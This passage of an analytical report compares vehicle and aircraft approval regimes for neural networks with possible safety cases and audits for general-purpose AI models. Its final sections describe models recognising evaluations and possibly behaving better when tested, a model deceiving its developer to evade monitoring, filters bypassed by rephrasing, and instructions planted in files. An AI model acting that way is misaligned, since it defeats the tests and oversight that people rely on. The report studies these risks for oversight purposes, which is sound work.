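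Unlike Regulation 157, the new texts use the competent and careful driver as the human benchmark throughout. But the benchmark is now harder to measure, because the draft global text has no counterpart to Regulation 157's cut-in formula. For instance, it requires that the system "shall detect and respond to objects and events relevant to its performance", but does not specify how often a network may miss one.

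Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, told NHTSA that a comparison with a hypothetical driver is insufficient without objective criteria. In its December 2024 survey, 59% of American adults strongly supported, and another 20% somewhat supported, a "vision test" to ensure that automated vehicles detect other vehicles, people and objects as well as a human driver would. An authority could build such a test from recordings that the manufacturer has never received and set a maximum miss rate for each kind of road user. The test would show only how the network handles those recordings, but it would give the authority a measurable standard for detection.

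In a September 2026 paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the British government pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment provision, and that some assessment provisions have no matching requirement. It asked the drafting group whether to align the assessment section, simplify it or remove it. Until the group decides, two authorities could reasonably check the same requirement in different ways.

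### The safety case and its audit

A safety case under the new rules consists of claims, arguments and evidence. The maker of a driverless taxi might claim that its car always stays behind a school bus with flashing lights. The argument could be that a network recognises the lights and a hand-written rule then keeps the car stationary. The evidence would include tests of the rule and the network's results on recorded encounters with buses.

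Annex 4 of Regulation 157 calls for most of this material, but organizing it in a single structure makes gaps easier to find. In the school bus example, an auditor could ask for evidence that no other rule ever overrides the one that keeps the car stationary. Such an override led to Waymo's recall. The structure doesn't help if neither the manufacturer nor the auditor thinks of the question.

The regulation also does not specify how good the evidence must be. SMIRK's detector often missed a construction worker, even though the system's safety case had clear claims, arguments and evidence.

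The manufacturer must describe how the system responds to failures. A proposal of 10 June 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, includes redundancy and "diversity of systems" among the possible responses. The distinction matters for neural networks because two networks trained on similar images provide redundancy but little diversity.

Regulation 157 requires periodic internal audits of the safety management system. According to Sidley, the draft global text also requires periodic external audits. Sandhu and colleagues add that the duties extend through the supply chain to software developers and service providers.

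Consumer Reports warns that under self-certification, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" unless national law requires an independent assessor.

Type approval guarantees a review by only one authority. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Switzerland asked in January 2026 whether the competence requirements in Regulation 185 also apply to authorities that receive an approval from abroad, and Britain replied that they apply only to the authority that grants it. This avoids an unreasonable burden on small countries, but it means that a country may have to accept a safety case for a neural network even if nobody in its own authority is qualified to find flaws in it.

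A supplier that sells the same driving software to several carmakers might prefer to have one authority audit it once. In October 2026, Britain and its approval authority presented initial ideas for approving an automated driving system as a separate technical unit, a procedure that already exists for parts such as lamps. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they expect this to allow independent audits and reduce repetition, but also expect difficulty dividing the requirements, withheld information and unclear legal responsibility. They suggest still validating the system in the vehicle. This is essential for a perception network because moving a camera from the roof to the windscreen changes every image the network receives.

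### Credible simulation

Regulation 157 already requires the maker to show that simulations agree with physical tests. The June proposal also requires the maker to document the scope of each simulation toolchain (the linked programs that produce a simulated test) and identify its limitations. For a learned component, the most important limitation is often what the simulation leaves out, such as the camera images a perception network needs.

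Even a toolchain that produces camera images can match the real error rate without predicting the individual errors. Suppose engineers photograph 1,000 scenes that each contain a truck and recreate each scene in the simulator. The detector misses 20 trucks in the photographs and 20 in the simulated images, so the error rates match. If it misses the truck in both versions of only four scenes, the simulator has predicted four of the 20 real misses. The maker could use the simulator to estimate how often the detector fails in scenes of this kind, but should not use it to identify which trucks the detector will miss. An auditor should therefore ask for a scene-by-scene comparison.

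According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain and the European Commission have proposed extending the approach of Regulation 185 to other vehicle regulations, wherever a maker wants to replace a physical test with a virtual one. The size of the safety margins and the qualifications a technical service needs to judge a simulation are still under discussion.

### Reports from the road

The new monitoring rules clearly improve on those in Regulation 157. Sandhu and colleagues list collisions, driving outside the ODD, cybersecurity incidents, emergency manoeuvres and unauthorised modifications among the reportable events. The manufacturer must report critical events promptly, send follow-up reports within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year.

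The addition of emergency manoeuvres to the listed events is valuable because the authority can learn of a weakness before anyone is hurt, for example when a network detects a stationary truck so late that the car only just stops. However, none of the listed events clearly covers a car that drives past a stopped school bus without an emergency manoeuvre.

Op den Camp and de Gelder argue that monitoring should show early when a system's responses differ from those expected of the system that passed the assessment. The European Commission is studying indicators for this purpose. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the Commission tested two of them on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from the American SHRP2 recordings. Following distance scored 0.883 and time to collision 0.832 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

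Both indicators are less reliable when the car itself calculates them. If the network overlooks a truck, the car may not record the short gap to it. The maker needs a second source, such as radar or a later analysis of the camera images, to find these cases, which matter most.

CLEPA warns that excessive storage requirements would raise costs and complicate vehicle design, but Consumer Reports wants more detail recorded, including the distance driven with the system on, whether the system had left its operational design domain and whether a remote assistant was involved. For learned components, a sensible compromise would be to keep full sensor data only for the seconds around a reportable event.

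### AI in the regulation and its guidance

A technology-neutral regulation gives auditors few specific questions to ask about a neural network. Sandhu and colleagues report one assumption about AI, which is that the software will not learn in the vehicle in a way that changes its driving in real time. They call this a prohibition, though an assumption is weaker. An authority could still refuse to approve cars that learn this way, on the grounds that the safety case would soon no longer match their software.

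According to GlobalAutoRegs, the industry groups CLEPA and OICA submitted a paper on 19 December 2025 to clarify the draft's statement on the use of artificial intelligence. The working party adopted the draft a month later.

A separate guidance document will help authorities and manufacturers interpret the requirements. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) describes a table that places explanations and examples beside the regulatory text. The table covers the structure of a safety case, confirmatory tests and simulation, and includes report templates and thresholds for critical events. The listed topics do not include machine learning. Under a proposed clarification in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the guidance would add no requirements, its examples would be optional, and authorities would assess each safety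 case on its own merits.

The World Forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Regulation 185 should have been in force for about two months by then, so the first applicants may have to rely on a draft.

Some seemingly simple requirements are hard to turn into a task for a neural network. In May 2026 the advocacy group Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users. The experts replied that the draft already lists animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Some asked whether the new definition would oblige a car to respond to insects, and the experts agreed to discuss it further. A maker has to decide which animals count before it can label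 its training images, and two makers may decide differently.

Two governments have since proposed filling the gap on AI, both in papers that GlobalAutoRegs summarises. Japan wants the drafting group to identify the problems of end-to-end systems and discuss whether these systems need their own requirements before amending the text. It mentions limited insight into decisions, poor reproducibility and the difficulty of finding the cause of an accident, but it also expects more flexible driving and less dependence on detailed maps.

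The Netherlands instead proposes an AI management system, an audited set of processes for data, training, testing, changes and monitoring. The proposal would require neither special tests for AI products nor new approvals for updated models. The audits would let authorities ask the questions about training data that Annex 4 lacks. But updating a model without a new approval would be safe only with agreed limits on the new version's errors, as in a predetermined change control plan.

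### The UN working group on AI

Britain and Germany pointed out in March 2025 that manufacturers were presenting vehicles in which AI performed safety-critical functions, but authorities and technical services lacked "a frame of reference for auditing such development processes", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* (2025). The World Forum set up a working group to review existing standards and write a guide to best practice.

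The group's draft of April 2026 defines AI-based systems as "connectionist systems trained using machine learning algorithms", which in practice means neural networks. According to UNECE, the draft groups the risks of these systems by five life-cycle stages. The table adds an invented example for a network that detects trucks.

| Stage | Risks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Errors in specifying the AI and its use | The requirements omit overturned trucks |
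| Architecture and training | Black-box behaviour, lack of robustness | Light spray hides a truck, and engineers cannot explain why |
| Data management | Data poisoning, distribution shift | All the training images come from summer |
| Verification and validation | Insufficient test coverage | No test image shows a truck in low sun |
| In-use monitoring | Concept drift, limited failure detection | New truck designs appear, and nobody notices the misses |

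GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence* lists seven further risks that affect the whole life cycle, including poor documentation and processes that drift over time. It gives example practices for each risk from standards such as ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. An auditor could turn the list into useful questions, but would still have to decide which answers are good enough.

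The group has become less ambitious since it began. Its revised terms of reference, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group* (2026), replace the guide to best practice with a reference document that includes guiding questions and answers. The European Commission doubted whether the new terms would meet several countries' needs. Sweden supported them but pointed out that somebody would eventually have to clarify how authorities should assess AI.

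UNECE reports that in June 2026 the experts limited the document to driving functions and asked for another year, so they now plan to submit a formal version in June 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, their drafting instructions are to use conceptual language and avoid "prescriptive guidance". General language makes agreement easier among countries with different legal systems, but it also makes the document less likely to supply the frame of reference that Britain and Germany asked for.

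### The EU's AI Act and Regulation 2022/1426

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains the kind of requirements that these vehicle rules lack. Providers of high-risk AI systems must, for example, manage the quality of their training data, keep technical documentation and ensure human oversight. But Article 2(2) exempts products covered by several older safety laws, including those on vehicle type approval, from most of the Act. For automated cars, Article 109 instead requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under vehicle law.

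A carmaker therefore doesn't need a second certificate under the AI Act for its pedestrian detector. This avoids conflicting decisions by two authorities. Britain and Germany had also argued in their proposal that general AI laws may not suit cars. The disadvantage is that the Act's data requirements apply to the detector only if the Commission writes them into vehicle law. The Commission must take them into account, but this leaves it considerable freedom.

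The most relevant of these detailed rules is *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, on automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles. It set rules for automation above level 3, the highest level Regulation 157 covers. As published in 2022, it covered vehicles that drive themselves within a predefined area or along a fixed route, as well as automated parking.

Its approach lies between those of the two UN regulations. The recitals on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, list an audited safety concept, a safety management system, criteria for assessing simulations and reports on vehicles in use. They also list predefined parameters for traffic scenarios, which bring it closer to Regulation 157. The Commission has since amended the text, and the current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026.

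Inside Global Tech expects the EU to bring Regulation 185 into its own approval system soon, and the regulation will then overlap with the EU's own rules for driverless vehicles. An approval under Regulation 185 has a commercial advantage because countries outside the EU will recognise it too.

### Follow-up in the United States and China

The United States helped develop the global text but has not made it law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member of the 1998 Agreement should start a process to adopt all or part of such a text, and must give written notice if it finds it cannot. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the text into its regulations.

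One obstacle is that US federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective. A manufacturer that certifies its own cars needs a criterion it can apply itself, such as a stopping distance, and "free from unreasonable risk" is hard to apply that way.

NHTSA is working on voluntary guidance instead. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it opened a docket on 31 July 2026 and will accept comments for a year on possible chapters about safety management systems, safety cases, roadworks, remote assistance and other subjects. It also wants to renew its mandatory incident reporting with what it calls streamlined requirements, which would reduce the burden on companies and focus on safety-critical information.

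In January 2026, China's representative described a national regulation that builds on the draft global text and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A car with a safety case written for Regulation 185 may therefore need additional evidence before its maker can sell it in China.

### Reservations and the second phase

The motorists' federation FIA welcomed the new rules but does not regard them as proof that the technology is safe. Its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) calls them the beginning of a framework that regulators must adapt as evidence from the road accumulates. FIA insists that responsibility must not pass to the user while the system is driving, and warns that drivers may confuse assistance systems with automated ones. CLEPA also sees a need for care at the boundary between the two.

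Europe may find it hard to collect the evidence that FIA wants. In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, which is about separate rules for driver assistance, the campaign group ETSC complains that no central EU agency monitors crashes involving assisted or automated driving. It wants an EU road safety agency that can investigate these crashes independently. Reports under Regulation 185 would be much more useful to such an agency than to many national authorities that each receive only a few.

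The drafters plan to address most of the criticism in a second phase of work. Its mandate provides for at least two rounds of amendments to both texts, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and the first meeting takes place in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026. A separate workshop will gather what authorities and manufacturers learn as they apply the rules.

Proposals already exist to address FIA's concern about the user. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC want the car to switch off films and similar entertainment as soon as it begins to hand over control. The system would reduce its control gradually and could take it back if the person was not driving safely. A hand on the steering wheel would no longer be enough to show that the person was ready. The person would have to be in a position to operate the controls and respond appropriately. These changes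 would make a planned handover safer, but they would not help when a network fails to detect an obstacle and the car never issues a takeover request.

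## Carrying the structure to aircraft and to general-purpose AI models

Under Regulations 157 and 185, authorities approve a whole car, with few requirements for the neural network inside it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) plans to assess the learned component itself. Its March 2024 concept paper is the most detailed account so far of what an authority could ask a maker to prove about a network.

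### Learning assurance

Aviation authorities normally rely on development assurance, in which engineers trace every requirement down to the code, as carmakers do under ISO 26262. EASA keeps this approach for the aircraft and its systems but acknowledges that it does not suit parts trained on data. It proposes learning assurance for those parts. The maker has to show, with adequate confidence, that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the component meets its requirements, generalises to new inputs and is robust.

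The steps form a W instead of the usual V. Engineers write the component's requirements, collect and check the data, train the network and verify it on their development computers. They then convert it for the aircraft's hardware and verify it again. The W-shaped process came from an earlier project between EASA and Daedalean, a company that develops camera-based systems for aircraft.

The component also gets its own operational design domain (ODD), separate from the conditions in which the aircraft may use the system. Suppose a network finds the runway in camera images. The system's domain might specify daylight and a minimum visibility. The network's ODD adds whatever affects its input, such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. Its ranges may be narrower than the system's, or occasionally wider if extra training data improve performance. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain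 Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, by Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), develops this idea and contrasts it with how carmakers define ODDs.

A carmaker could immediately add contrast and blur to its ODD, which would capture conditions that "daylight and no snow" misses. The ODD would still omit any attribute nobody thought of, such as a load sticking out behind a truck, so EASA also asks for requirements on detecting inputs unlike the training data.

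The data requirements would fill the largest gap in Annex 4 of Regulation 157. The maker must specify details of the data, including where they came from, how people labelled them, how accurate and representative they are, and how they are protected from corruption. The maker also needs separate datasets for training, for choosing between versions and for the final test. In safety-related uses, the test set may not share any data points with the others. If engineers revise the network after it fails the final test, they may need a new test set.

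### Evidence that a network generalises

EASA also asks for "quantifiable generalisation bounds", which are limits on how much worse the network may perform in service than in development. One classical bound uses the network's VC dimension *d*, a measure of how complicated a pattern it can fit. With *N* training examples, the gap *G* between the two error rates satisfies, with probability 1 − *δ*,

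*G* < √[(*d* ln(2*N*/*d*) + ln(1/*δ*)) / *N*]

The bound gets tighter with more data and looser with a more complex network, and for large networks it is useless in practice. If a detector the size of SMIRK's had a VC dimension of 7.5 million, equal to its number of parameters, its developers would need about 930 billion training images to guarantee a gap below one percentage point. EASA concedes that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks "without an unreasonable amount of training data".

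The agency suggests deriving the bound from the test set instead, so that the network's complexity doesn't matter. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, about 15,000 test images are enough to show with 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most one percentage point above the measured one. The images must be independent and come from the same mix of conditions as the flights. SMIRK's final test had over 200,000 images but only three people, so it would not qualify. One percentage point is also a wide margin for a safety-critical part. Showing that a network errs less than once in 100,000 images takes about 300,000 independent images with no errors.

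Other objectives concern stability. The maker has to examine how much the network changes when some training images or the random starting values change, and how its output responds to sensor noise. It must also test the network on unfamiliar inputs and on inputs designed to mislead it. Mathematical proofs of robustness exist, but the agency notes that they currently appear limited to small regions around particular inputs.

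In a separate two-year research project, the testing laboratory LNE and the companies Airbus Protect and Numalis looked for concrete ways to meet these objectives, according to EASA.

### The limits on what EASA will accept

Aviation sorts software and hardware into five assurance levels, from A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, to E, where it has no effect on safety. For networks trained on labelled examples, EASA will initially accept nothing above level C, because it has little experience and lacks agreed methods for the higher levels. Level B covers failures that could kill a small number of people on board. A car that fails to detect a stopped truck on a motorway could also kill a small number of people on board, so under a comparable rule no authority could approve a car with level 3 automation that relied on a network alone to detect the truck.

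The agency also rules out learning in service. It does not allow makers to lower the assurance level of items inside the learned component, so they cannot use the ISO 26262 method of splitting a demanding requirement between two networks. A conventional monitor outside the component could presumably still meet part of the requirement.

The 2024 paper is also limited to Levels 1 and 2 of EASA's autonomy scale, which differs from the scale for cars. At Level 1 the AI supports a person who decides and acts. At Level 2 it may act by itself under full human oversight, and at Level 3 it has full authority. A car whose driver may read a book would probably count as Level 3 on EASA's scale.

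These limits make the approach credible, but they also mean nobody has tried it on a component as critical as a car's pedestrian detector.

### Rules, standards and the first applicants

The concept paper is non-binding guidance. EASA published its first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. Their stated purpose is to translate the high-risk requirements of the EU's AI Act into detailed specifications for aviation. For cars, the Act leaves this step to the European Commission. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the comment period closed in March and that EASA had still not issued its responses in September.

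A second proposal is meant to apply the general framework to individual fields of aviation. In *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, Bailey (2025) expected it during 2026, but it had not appeared by September. On 3 June 2026, the agency released a draft third issue of the concept paper. According to EASA (2026), the draft adds Level 3 systems and networks that learn by trial and error, and was open for consultation until 12 August.

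Industry is writing the matching standard, which the European organisation EUROCAE will publish as ED-324 and SAE International as ARP6983. Their joint committee has existed since 2019. In August 2025 its members aimed to publish in June 2026, according to slides in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The target is now 31 December 2026, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists the document as a draft, with supporting information and worked use cases to follow in 2027. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes it as the first international standard of its kind. The European group's chairs come from Airbus and Thales, which also employ several of the engineers who wrote Delseny and colleagues' white paper. This brings practical knowledge to the standard, but it also means that future applicants are drafting the requirements they will have to meet.

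AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, reported in late 2025 that no safety-critical AI had been certified for civil aviation. PilotEye, a system from Daedalean and the avionics maker Avidyne that uses cameras to spot other aircraft, was likely to be the first. EASA and its American counterpart, the FAA, were reviewing it together. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, thought a warning system for runway overruns might be certified even earlier. In September 2026, EASA's overview for Asian and Pacific authorities still described AI in aircraft as something industry was exploring, and listed no approved product (EASA (2026)).

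The overview suggests questions to put to any applicant, including what the system should *not* be used for, and questions about what expertise and access the authority itself needs. A vehicle authority could use most of these questions now, but the one about excluded uses is hard to answer for a general-purpose AI model.

### An operating domain for a model that accepts any request

A general-purpose model, such as the language models behind chatbots, responds to almost any request in words, and often to images and sound. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer then at the security company Trail of Bits, proposed that such models should have an ODD too. Safety engineers assess a system's hazards in a particular use. Without a defined use, there are too many possible applications to assess. Khlaaf therefore wants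 developers to state where and for what purpose people will use a model, and to analyse the hazards within those limits.

The proposal identifies the right problem. Nobody can judge whether a model is safe without knowing what it will be used for, just as nobody can judge whether an engine is safe without knowing whether it will drive a lawnmower or a helicopter. But a developer that sells access to everyone cannot declare a narrow domain without changing its business, and the nearest existing equivalents to such a declaration are weak. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a model's intended uses and any general restrictions on it. Customers can ignore these terms of use, whereas Drive Pilot will not switch on outside its mapped motorways even if the driver wants it to.

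Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block certain subjects. A filter is a kind of domain monitor, but its task is harder than detecting fog from a car, because a person who wants a forbidden answer can deliberately rephrase the question until the filter lets it through.

### Arguing that a model lacks a dangerous ability

Some researchers avoid the domain problem by arguing from what a model cannot do. If no request can make the model carry out a serious cyberattack, it no longer matters who uses it or why. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, lists inability as one of four kinds of argument a developer could use.

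*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, works out such an argument for hacking. It starts from the claim that the model does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk and breaks this down in steps:

1. Describe the ways in which the model could lead to harm, for example by helping a beginner steal a company's customer records.
2. For each one, choose tasks that stand in for the real crime, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a test server.
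3. Specify the conditions of the test, including what tools and how many attempts the model gets.
4. Connect the results to the claim. If the model cannot do the easier substitute task, it presumably cannot do the real one.

This is a proper safety case, and its structure is more explicit than anything Regulation 157 requires. An auditor can challenge each step separately, for example by asking whether a hacker might reach the same goal without the skill that the substitute task measures. The main weakness is the evidence, because a failed attempt at the task may only mean that the testers used poor instructions or tools.

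Tests can also miss abilities that succeed only rarely. A model that succeeds at a harmful task in 1% of attempts has a 37% chance of failing 100 test attempts in a row, and the testers would then report that it lacks the ability. A criminal who can check each result and try 500 times would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. A car meets rare dangerous scenes only as often as traffic produces them, but people deliberately search for a model's rare dangerous answers, so an average failure rate predicts harm much less well for models than for cars.

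An inability argument also has no equivalent of the competent and careful driver. Regulation 157 can require a system to avoid the collisions a careful person would have avoided, because driving is a single task that people do every day. No single person can be the standard for a model that writes contracts, diagnoses rashes and repairs software. Developers can compare the harm people could do with the model to the harm they could do without it, for instance by giving one group of beginners the model and another only a search engine. That measures the added risk for one task and one group, and someone still has to decide how much added risk is acceptable.

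A safety case based on inability holds only while the model remains unable. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. Such a safety case could have been sound for the older model and false for its successors, so the whole argument has to be made again for every new version.

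### Outside evaluators

The nearest thing to a technical service for general-purpose models is a group of outside evaluators with access to the developer's internal work. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it would give six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published a month later, describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

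This goes further than Regulation 157 in one respect. An auditor under Annex 4 inspects the hazard analysis at the maker's offices and then leaves, while an embedded evaluator can follow how a model changes during development and hear the staff's concerns. The evaluators may also publish, whereas RDW's file on Tesla is confidential.

But these evaluators have much less power than an approval authority. The developer chooses them, agrees with them on their access, and can presumably end the arrangement. It can also release a model without their consent. Comparing them to resident bank examiners overstates their power, because a bank cannot dismiss its regulator.

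Illinois passed the first American state law requiring annual independent audits of large developers of advanced models, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits begin in 2028, and auditors will need a standard to audit against by then. Under the Californian and New York laws, each developer publishes its own safety framework, so an auditor who checks only whether a company follows its framework could give a clean report to a company whose framework is lax. Regulation 157 at least specifies a comparison with a careful driver and a minimum set of tests.

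### Incident reports and new versions

The reporting duties are stricter than those in Regulation 157. California has required developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour deadline from 1 January 2027 for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million, which is small for companies of that size.

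California requires developers to report some critical incidents in which nobody has been hurt. One example is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The authority therefore learns of near misses as well as accidents. But the law focuses on catastrophes, so a chatbot that regularly gives wrong doses for a common medicine could harm many people, one at a time, without triggering a report.

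As with driverless taxis, an authority also needs a denominator to turn reports into rates. For a model, this might be the number of conversations, or the number in which someone asked about medicines. Only the developer has these figures.

Versions are easier to identify than to assess. A developer can freeze a model's parameters and give them a number, much as R157SWIN identifies a car's software, and California requires a new public report when a developer releases a new model or substantially modifies an old one. The law doesn't settle what "substantially" means in practice, and a retrained truck detector raises the same difficulty under Regulation 156. Freezing a general-purpose model's parameters also doesn't fix what it can do, because a developer can give it new abilities by adding a web browser and permission to run programs.

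### When the model recognises the test

Every element discussed so far assumes that behaviour in a test resembles behaviour in use. Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case in vehicle approval in which that assumption failed. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that recognised the official emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and engine running time. The exhaust controls worked fully during the test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, many of them approved in Europe on the basis of laboratory tests.

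General-purpose models can recognise tests without being programmed to. Their training data includes a great deal about AI testing, and test scenarios often look artificial. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

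Considering the possibility is not the same as behaving differently because of it. A careful person may suspect a test and act as usual. To see how much could be at stake, assume the worst: the model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test and misbehaves at a fixed rate otherwise. If it suspects a test in a share *a* of test cases and a share *b* of real ones, then

real rate of misbehaviour / measured rate = (1 − *b*) / (1 − *a*)

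With *a* at 96% and *b* at, say, 20%, the test would understate the problem twentyfold. If the model suspected a test just as often in real use, the ratio would be 1 and the test would be accurate. Similarly, a Volkswagen whose software always detected a test would have kept its emissions controls fully active on the road. An authority should therefore ask how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use as well as during the evaluation.

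Researchers can also test directly whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed internal signals associated with this recognition, and misaligned behaviour became somewhat more common in some cases. This is evidence that recognition can affect behaviour, though such interventions may also disturb other processes in the network.

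The Volkswagen case was easier to resolve. Engineers had written the recognition rule, so an investigator with the source code could find it and a court could hold people responsible. The remedy was also simple, because researchers at West Virginia University had already exposed the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. The EU later added road measurements to its emissions approval. The equivalent for models is to examine samples of real use, or to replay real tasks so that the test contains nothing artificial to recognise. Embedded evaluators are well placed to do this if the developer's privacy rules let them see the conversations. Tasks in which a model acts through tools are harder to replay, because the web pages and programs it used must respond as they did before.

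### Approving one use at a time

Khlaaf's proposal suggests a way to avoid most of these problems. An authority can approve a product that uses the general model for one purpose, treating the model as a bought-in part, without having to approve the model itself.

In the approach Adler and Klaes describe for organising the argument, a component's supplier writes a safety case that guarantees certain properties as long as stated assumptions hold, and the product's maker shows that those assumptions hold. In their example, an infrared camera detects workers only if body heat is visible through their clothing, so the operating company may have to restrict what the workers wear. A model's developer could similarly guarantee performance on short English messages and leave the customer to ensure that nothing else reaches the model.

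Pilot assistance is a good test because EASA's concept paper lists suggesting radio frequencies among its use cases. Suppose a general-purpose language model runs on a cockpit computer. A controller tells the crew to contact the next control centre on a new frequency, and speech recognition software turns the message into text. The model then suggests a frequency, which the pilot checks and confirms. The design and numbers in this example are invented.

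The domain is now narrow. The input is a controller's message, and a conventional program can reject any suggestion that isn't on the published list of frequencies for the region. The equivalent of the careful driver is a competent pilot copying down the same message. If pilots make one mistake in 1,000 messages, a model that handles 3,000 independent messages without an error has a lower error rate, with 95% confidence. Recognition of the test is a minor concern, because evaluators can replay recorded messages that look exactly like those in flight. Each correction by a pilot can be logged, and because the number of messages is known, the log gives a correction rate. The parameters stay frozen, and a new version has to pass a comparison on secret recordings, as in a change control plan.

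The data requirements are harder to meet. The airline supplier that builds the product did not train the model and probably cannot find out where all of its training text came from. The supplier can make the final test independent of the training data by recording new messages after training ended. EASA lets an applicant trace outside data back to a stage later than their true origin if the applicant explains how the source was managed up to that stage, but this still requires cooperation from the model's developer. A small network trained only on radio messages would satisfy an auditor far more easily, which is a good reason to prefer it if it works equally well.

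The list of valid frequencies also does not prevent one dangerous error, in which the model suggests a frequency that exists but belongs to the wrong control centre. A pilot who has seen 999 correct suggestions may confirm the next one without checking. EASA warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The supplier would have to measure how often pilots catch deliberately wrong suggestions and include the pilots' misses in the error rate.

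Use-by-use approval works about as well for this product as it does for a car, because the designers removed nearly everything general about the model. They could not do the same for an assistant that writes software for a bank, reads whatever files it finds and runs the programs it has written. Its purpose is easy to state, but the files may contain any text, including instructions an attacker has planted, and the assistant is permitted to do almost anything a computer can do. The cockpit approval would also provide no evidence of what the same model can do for a stranger who reaches it through a chat window.
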